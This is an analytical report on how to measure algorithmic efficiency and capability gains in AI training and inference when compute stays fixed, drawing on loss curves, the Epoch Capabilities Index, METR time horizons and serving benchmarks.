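Epoch AI's review compares GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with the company's gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The review converts this improvement into an equivalent gain in compute, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's older models, and gets 2–5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32× and about 3,000×, so even this simple comparison leaves the compute equivalent far less certain than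 the improvement in score. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model reasoning before it answers, or from larger models that OpenAI trained in the meantime.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI programming start-up Magic, provides a more striking case. It describes a model trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of GPT-3's compute, that roughly matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a pretrained model that took 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. Magic compared the two by bits per byte, a version of loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The imagined fleet of 100,000 accelerators could complete Magic's run in a little over an hour.

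| Test material | Magic's model (bits per byte) | DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 48× |
| Recent research papers | 0.407 | 0.404 | 45× |
| Worked mathematics problems | 0.647 | 0.678 | 127× |

The estimated gains, which come from a curve fitted to Magic's own runs, range from 21× on mathematics papers to 120× on computer science papers. Magic chose training data that favoured programming and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so part of the gain reflects that choice. The worked mathematics problems include solutions written by another AI model, Kimi K3, and a low loss on them may partly reflect familiarity with Kimi K3's style. Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

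Lower loss did not immediately make Magic's model as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro. After a short period of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), it solved 31% of a private set of competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek model solved 65%. A larger Magic model, trained with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, solved 72% with about a sixth of DeepSeek's pretraining compute, a much smaller advantage than 50×. But Magic presumes that the finished models it compared against had used orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning.

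The comparison with DeepSeek also reflects differences between companies' methods at one time, so it does not give an annual rate. DeepSeek's model was among the latest open ones when Magic tested it. Magic's own progress over time is closer to the case of a fixed fleet. The company says it concentrated on efficiency because it did not have 100,000 chips. Its main runs shrank from 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP in early 2026 to 1.63 × 10^24 in September, while by its own measure their efficiency rose about 260-fold. Some of that gain was catching up, since Magic's late-2024 recipe was 5.6 to 24 times less efficient than the open models the company later overtook. The improvement came from tens of changes to the design, optimiser, training objective and data, each of which Magic tested by training three models of different sizes. The 50× figure excludes the compute for those tests.

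## Checking whether gains persist when compute stops growing

Most measured rates of algorithmic progress come from years in which the compute used in training runs grew about fourfold a year. These rates apply to a fixed fleet only if better methods would have helped as much in runs that stayed the same size. This is true of methods whose compute-equivalent gain is the same at every size. If a method's gain increases with size, part of the measured progress came from the extra compute and would have stopped when the runs stopped growing.

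### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose that the avoidable loss falls with compute along one curve for an old method and along a steeper curve for a new one:

old method: avoidable loss = a × C^(−α)

new method: avoidable loss = b × C^(−β), where β is larger than α

Setting the two losses equal gives the gain f(C), where C is the old method's compute:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

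If the slopes are the same, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is constant. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute as long as both curves hold.

For example, suppose α is 0.06, β is 0.09, and a company adopts the new method when its runs use 10^18 FLOP and the gain is 2. The company finds no further improvements, but the compute per run grows fourfold each year.

| Year | Company's run (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
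|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 2 × 10^18 | 2× |
| 1 | 4 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 4× |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 8× |
| 5 | 10^21 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 64× |

Anyone who compared each year's model with the old method would conclude that the company's algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year. If the runs stopped growing in year 5, the gain would stay at 64 and the apparent progress would end immediately.

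### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text. The Transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTMs had a single layer because a two-layer version did worse at both the smallest and largest sizes.

In the component experiments, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an avoidable loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. A Transformer needs roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP to reach the lower loss. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so the advantage grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, or about 3.6 times for every hundredfold increase in C.

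Most other changes did not behave this way. The "retro" Transformer, with its older components, had nearly the same slope as the modern one, so the modest advantage of the newer components changed little as the models grew. The choice between the AdamW and SGD optimisers also had little effect on the slope.

The fitted curves give a gain of about 77× when extended to the compute of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. That is close to the 60× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed to the same transition. Researchers disagree about whether a model's design usually affects the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, as well as work on other designs and optimisers that found little change in the slope.

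### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change corrected the advice developers followed when planning a run. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, a tenfold increase in compute means about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many training tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after a model the team trained. Later studies traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small test models, parameters that Kaplan's team left out of the count, and a warm-up phase that was the same length in every run.

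Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the error wasted, assuming the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, and a model trained by that rule could match the first model's loss with 3.4 times less compute. The same calculation gives almost no saving at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree, but a saving of about 18× at 10^24.

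For the imagined fleet's 100-day run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the correction would give a gain of about 230×. A company could get this gain only once, and only if it still followed Kaplan's rule. It is unclear how many developers ever followed the rule closely, so the calculation shows only how much the correction could have contributed to past progress.

### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their results to the compute of notable models in 2023, with the LSTM as the reference algorithm.

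| Change | Extrapolated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | about 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300×, which is 88% of the total on a log scale, the natural way to divide up gains that multiply. The remaining 2.6× combines the gain from newer Transformer components with an assumed 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models.

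The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from published models. Gundlach and colleagues left out better tokenizers (perhaps 1.68×) and better data (perhaps up to 3×) because the evidence on both was too uncertain. Including both at those values would nearly close the gap.

These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The first version of the paper put the compute of notable models in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but its LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The curves therefore have to hold over another five orders of magnitude. The latest version includes somewhat larger LSTMs, but they reduce the gap only slightly.

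Small errors in the slope greatly change an extrapolation this long. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, the gain extrapolated to a Transformer run of 10^22 FLOP would fall by about half. An error of that size is quite possible because the LSTM has had so little tuning at larger sizes. Epoch AI also points out that the scale dependence could change with scale. The direction of the result is more certain than the 3,360× figure, since the gap was already widening within the range of the experiments.

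### Choosing the reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the one before. The efficiency of the series grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because each larger run widens the Transformer's lead, but it doesn't grow relative to dense Transformers, because the assumed mixture-of-experts gain is 2× at every size.

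Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first compares current models with a design that leading developers no longer use. A company planning for a fixed number of accelerators needs the second kind of comparison, with its current method as the reference and its actual compute as C. Otherwise it could keep measuring a 63% annual gain while its own models did not improve.

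This also affects how to read the rates estimated from published models. The usual scaling-law regressions assume the gain is the same at every compute level, so they count improvements that may have come from larger runs as gains from the passage of time.

### Holding compute at 10^18 FLOP

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the two cases using the first version of the paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155× over the same years, doubling about every 13 months. The annual gain was about 3.5× in the first case and 1.9× in the second.

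Even 1.9× a year is probably too high for a company that already uses Transformers, because most of the 155× gain came from switching away from LSTMs. Replacing Kaplan's rule with the Chinchilla rule adds little at 10^18 FLOP, where the two are almost equivalent. Everything else contributed about 2.6× over eight years, which is 13% a year, or a doubling roughly every six years.

But the 13% excludes gains from better data and post-training. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data alone gave a gain of about 1.5× a year. The slow rate therefore applies to the design and training methods that Gundlach and colleagues included. A company with a fixed fleet could probably do better if it kept improving its data.

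Gundlach and colleagues later lowered their estimate of the total gain at 2023 compute from 6,930× to 3,360×, so the 21,400× figure would presumably fall too. The contrast between growing and constant compute should still hold, because in both versions the same two changes account for about nine tenths of the gain on a log scale.

### An experiment on frozen compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* whether language models would keep improving if the world's computing power stayed at its current level. They divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They tested several of each on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

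Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain was the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the changed model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a changed model never reached that loss, the comparison used the lowest loss it reached.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× | Independent |
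| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× | Independent |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× | Independent |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× | Independent |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× | Dependent |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing data between attention heads, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. FlashAttention barely affected the number of steps, as expected, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

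Sanderson and colleagues conclude from the combined gain of up to 3.5× that a freeze would slow progress without stopping it. This is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which makes it hard to call the changes independent of compute. These methods have also been available for years, so a leading company would already be using them or something better.

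The results for the compute-dependent changes are doubtful too. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline's best, so their gains should be at least 1 under the stated definition. In any case, models this small would not show a large benefit from either method. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay about the research, also found the multi-query results unclear.

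The team's review of earlier research fits better with Gundlach and colleagues' results. The team estimates gains of 20–50× for the Transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts models, but only about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. It classifies the two larger gains as compute-dependent. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of the team writes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that pattern continues, a freeze would leave the small improvements mostly intact and make the large ones harder to find.

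### What a large fixed fleet could still gain

A scale-dependent method needs large runs, but the runs do not have to keep growing. In the example with slopes of 0.06 and 0.09, a company whose runs had always used 10^21 FLOP would get the full 64× as soon as it adopted the new method. The imagined fleet can already train with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, far more than the runs that first showed the Transformer's advantage. Such a company would gain from new methods of this kind in occasional jumps, and its rate of progress would depend on how often researchers found them.

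Two historical cases are too few to estimate that frequency well. Two commenters on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, draw opposite conclusions from them. One argues that if two changes produced 91% of the gains, a third could have almost any effect. The other notes that the other improvements were all small, and expects software progress without more hardware to be disappointing. The second view is a better guide to a typical year, but it is little help in estimating the chance of another change as large as the Transformer.

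The next major algorithmic innovation may be harder to find with limited compute. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer's advantage was only about 6× at 10^15 FLOP but more than 100× at 10^23, so a researcher who tested it only in tiny runs could have underrated it. Small tests can also overrate an innovation. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

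The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume 2×, while Forethought cites one study that estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20× at only 10^20. A commenter on the forum post explains why some comparisons find smaller gains. By the commenter's reading of a 2025 study, a model that activates one in eight of its experts gains about 3× over a dense model, and one that activates one in 32 gains about 6×. These models need three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, so an experiment that uses the same ratio of data to parameters for every model will underestimate their gains.

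If the larger estimates are right, even more of the past progress depended on growing compute, and the model series in Gundlach and colleagues' example would show some growth against dense Transformers too. A well-designed mixture-of-experts model would also give a large fleet a gain of more than 2×. But most leading developers already use this design, so their remaining gain would have to come from better versions of it.

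Periods in which training runs hardly grew give more direct evidence that progress can continue without larger runs. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods. Magic's main runs became smaller during 2026 while their measured efficiency rose. Neither case is a true freeze, because the industry's total computing power kept growing and developers could learn from larger models elsewhere.

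The benefit of better data also depends on scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering improves small runs but eventually hurts as compute grows, at which point it is best not to filter at all. A filtering method that works well in a small test might therefore not help the imagined fleet.

Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in the evidence. Developers now use it to train models to reason through tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Forethought considers this probably the greatest source of improvement in recent years. No published study reports how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. One reason to expect the gain to grow with scale is that a model learns from its successes, and a weak model may have too few of them. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a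 much lower level than large ones.

The effect would be difficult to measure properly. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, any of which could change the result. Much of its value may also lie in helping models with tasks unlike those in training, and there is no agreed way to measure that. If its benefits do depend on scale, a company with a large fixed fleet would be well placed to use them, while one limited to small models would not.

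### Limits on training compute

Whether gains persist at constant compute matters to governments that might cap the size of training runs. The proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. Its restrictions on research reflect an expectation that the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap would match the capability that initially required about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

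Forethought argues that the threefold rate is too high for a world with a cap, because much of the historical progress depended on growing runs. A cap would then be more effective than its proposers thought, and restrictions on research would be less necessary. How much more effective it would be depends on which gains would continue. After five years, a run at the cap would be equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP if gains continued at 13% a year, or almost 10^25 FLOP at the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured for better data and training recipes together.

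Those two figures come from much smaller runs and leave out post-training. Developers could also train smaller models using older ones that were trained, before the cap took effect, with more compute than it allows. Scale dependence therefore weakens the case for restricting research but does not eliminate that case.

*AI 2040* has the opposite implication. It is a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts. Its recommended "Plan A" would allow training runs to grow from about 10^26 FLOP today to 10^32 in 2035 while governments slowed algorithmic progress. The plan relies on extensive monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit, and China would know where almost all American chips were.

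Knowing where the chips are would not stop researchers from noticing better methods, and Forethought argues that larger runs would make these easier to notice. If the Transformer were invented only now, a badly built one would still beat an LSTM by perhaps 100×, compared with 1,000× for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss it. Under the exponents Gundlach and colleagues fitted, increasing a Transformer's compute from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP would multiply its advantage over an LSTM by about 200. An undiscovered method with a similar slope advantage over today's models would become more valuable, and harder to suppress, each time the permitted runs grew.

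## Measuring the gain in capability

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so a company can't use it to learn which problems its models can now solve. For that, researchers measure performance, chiefly through pretraining loss, indices that combine many tests, and the length of the tasks a model can complete. Estimates of when AI improved and by how much often differ depending on the measure used.

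### Pretraining loss

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's base models (those with pretraining only) on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company had tried its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year before it switched to one with a loss of about 0.76, which began to solve them.

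A model with a loss of L gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−L). This probability is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that solved the mathematics problems. Lowering the loss by 0.01 raises it by about 1% in relative terms. The differences between models look small compared with the change in what they can do, probably because much of any program is easy to predict and the gains on the hard parts are larger than the average shows.

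Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knew beforehand that mathematical discoveries would start near a loss of 0.76. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The comparison has limits even among OpenAI's models, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on such different text that their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

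Comparing models from different companies is harder. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, notes that the two figures are comparable because Microsoft used the same test files and tokenizer. If another company's tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher. Suleyman suggests switching to bits per byte, which solves that problem but would not correct for differences in training data. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else.

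### Converting loss to effective compute

A scaling law can turn a fall in loss into a multiple of effective compute. If avoidable loss is proportional to C^(−0.093), the multiple is

((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/0.093)

where E is the unavoidable loss. The exponent comes from Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers, which trained on web text, so it serves only as an illustration here. The table applies the formula to the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, and to a further fall to 0.70.

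| Assumed floor E | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7× | 2.4× |
| 0.3 | 21× | 4.5× |
| 0.5 | 130× | 17× |
| 0.6 | 1,200× | 160× |

The rows use the same measured losses and differ only in the assumed floor, which could lie anywhere between zero and the lowest loss reached so far. The multiples also depend on the exponent, and halving it would square each of them.

A company can do better with its own models by training a series of different sizes with one recipe and one tokenizer, fitting both the exponent and the floor to the results, and using that curve for later comparisons. The fit will still be least certain near the floor, where a given improvement in loss represents the largest gain in effective compute.

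### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's series for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

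If the measurements are right, effective compute must have grown much faster than before, because standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. With the illustrative exponent and a loss floor of zero, it grew about 1.3× a year when loss was near 0.90 and about 8× a year when loss was near 0.80. With a floor of 0.5, the rates are 1.8× and about 270×.

The loss curve alone cannot show how much of this came from efficiency and how much from larger training runs. METR's researchers have put more weight on efficiency. One of them, posting as Tenobrus in a personal capacity, wrote that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. METR also ruled out extra compute as the cause of faster progress at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

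At OpenAI, compute probably contributed as well. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once and expanded its runs using compute it already had. This would also explain the very low growth rates before 2026. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI systems doing the research. The owner of a fixed fleet could repeat such a jump only once, and only if it had also been using too little of the fleet for pretraining.

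Anthropic's models provide better evidence that efficiency matters. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less. The imagined fleet of 100,000 accelerators could complete a run of that size in under a month. However, the smaller models may have learned partly from larger ones.

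Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. He also mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss would be about 0.96 in the new units, and the graph would understate the improvement during its flattest years by 0.05. Adding that improvement to those years would reduce the acceleration from about sevenfold to about fourfold. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

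Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The shapes suggest that some acceleration is real and that OpenAI's slow years exaggerate its size.

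### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests are useful for only a short time, because weak models score near zero and strong ones soon approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, links many tests of different difficulty into one scale. It uses a formula from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for comparing people who have taken different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

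Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program finds the values of all three that best match the known scores. The program can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a sharpness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. On a test twice as sharp, the model at 160 should score 88%, so a one-point gain in capability doesn't add a fixed amount to a test score. By convention, the index sets the size of a point by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Ratios between index scores aren't meaningful because they depend on the chosen scale, and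 an early version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. It scored 24 points above GPT-5, a slightly larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether the two gaps represent similar improvements depends on the index's formula, which assumes that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the data about as well and stretch parts of the scale, so the index is better at ranking models than at measuring acceleration.

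Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the results of later models. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for models that reason before answering and models that do not. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for these conditions. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

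An index that tracks the best model from any company can also hide changes in each company's own rate of progress. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a LessWrong thread that the ECI trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time speed-up from reasoning, about a year apart. A company with a fixed number of accelerators should therefore compare its new models with its own earlier ones on the same tests, rather than with the industry's best.

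### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original version of the metric combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 short software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

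METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. Leaving out the people who failed probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve such as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model should complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon is thus a measure of difficulty. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can take over any job a person does in that time.

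*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and 3 hours for GPT-5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

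Long horizons are difficult to measure because METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

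Performance on real work is also lower. METR's *Notes* include a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is less than a tenth of 27 hours, and the increase since March implies a doubling about every five months.

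The calculation is rough, because it uses only two points for each month and OpenAI estimated the length of the tasks. But it supports Naam's claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can handle. It gives less support to his claim that real-world performance is also growing far more slowly than benchmark performance, although he uses a stricter test, an 80% success rate.

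Tasks that need judgment are even harder to include, because nobody can check the answers automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models had improved from clearly below METR's standard a year earlier to borderline.

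Converting time horizons to effective compute has become unreliable too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a sensitivity at which doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year. It is more likely that newer training methods have made the horizon more sensitive to compute than it was for the two older model families used to estimate that sensitivity, or have lengthened it in ways that pretraining compute does not capture.

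### Why loss misses reasoning

In a loss test, the model reads text that somebody else wrote and predicts each token in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any intermediate steps. In chain-of-thought reasoning, it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, so it can spread the work on a problem over thousands of passes. This gives the model more computation for each answer without changing how well it predicts other people's text.

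Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to choose better steps and catch its mistakes. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. If training raises its reliability to 99% a step, it will solve the problem about 90% of the time, though its loss on a file of ordinary code might hardly change.

OpenAI's models show how large the difference can be. Kaplan used the losses and index scores below, which are given here as IT之家 reports them. The index scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

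| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | nearly 2 hours |

GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking the models by loss would put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, even though o3 scored higher. Anthropic saw the same pattern in three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

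The gap is wider over a longer period. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, the time horizon rose roughly 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss would have reflected almost none of this progress.

In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, Techkoll reports. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by reasoning better as well as by predicting text better, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much they rely on each. METR presents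 this as a possible explanation and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its main reports.

The distinction matters to a company with a fixed fleet because the two kinds of improvement require different amounts of chip time when the model runs. A model of the same size with a lower loss takes no more chip time per token than its predecessor. A model that reaches the same index score by writing ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much chip time per answer.

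## Measuring the output of chips that serve models

Besides training models, a fixed fleet has to answer users and run agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The usual measure of this work is tokens per second per chip. A company could raise this number by serving each user more slowly or by using a worse model, so it needs to be reported with the speed at which each user receives tokens and the quality of the model.

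### Sharing a chip among users

A model answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For example, a dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 needs at least 21 milliseconds to read that much, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second, even though the arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

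Batching uses this idle capacity by serving several users in the same step, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. The chip must also read the data it has stored for each user's earlier tokens. If this data takes up 0.3 GB per user, a batch of 32 users lengthens the step to about 24 milliseconds. Each user's speed falls from 48 to 42 tokens per second, while the chip's total output rises from 48 to about 1,350 tokens per second.

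Serving users faster than this lowers the output per chip, because the company has to split the model across several chips so that each reads only part of it. Eight H100s devoted to one user could reach at best about 380 tokens per second, or 48 per chip. Real systems show a similar trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which report on the firm's open InferenceX benchmark, describe one configuration in which raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip.

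MLPerf Inference, the serving counterpart of MLPerf Training, addresses the trade-off by testing each system under several speed requirements. The table shows results per chip, calculated by dividing the totals for the September 2026 round in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* by the number of chips. All results are for DeepSeek-R1, and entrants must keep at least 99% of the model's accuracy at 16-bit precision.

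| Tokens per second per chip | No speed limit | At least 12.5 per user | At least 67 per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 7,300 | 5,600 | 3,300 |
| GB300 | 9,400 | 7,000 | 3,600 |
| Rubin (preview) | 16,400 | 16,300 | 9,100 |

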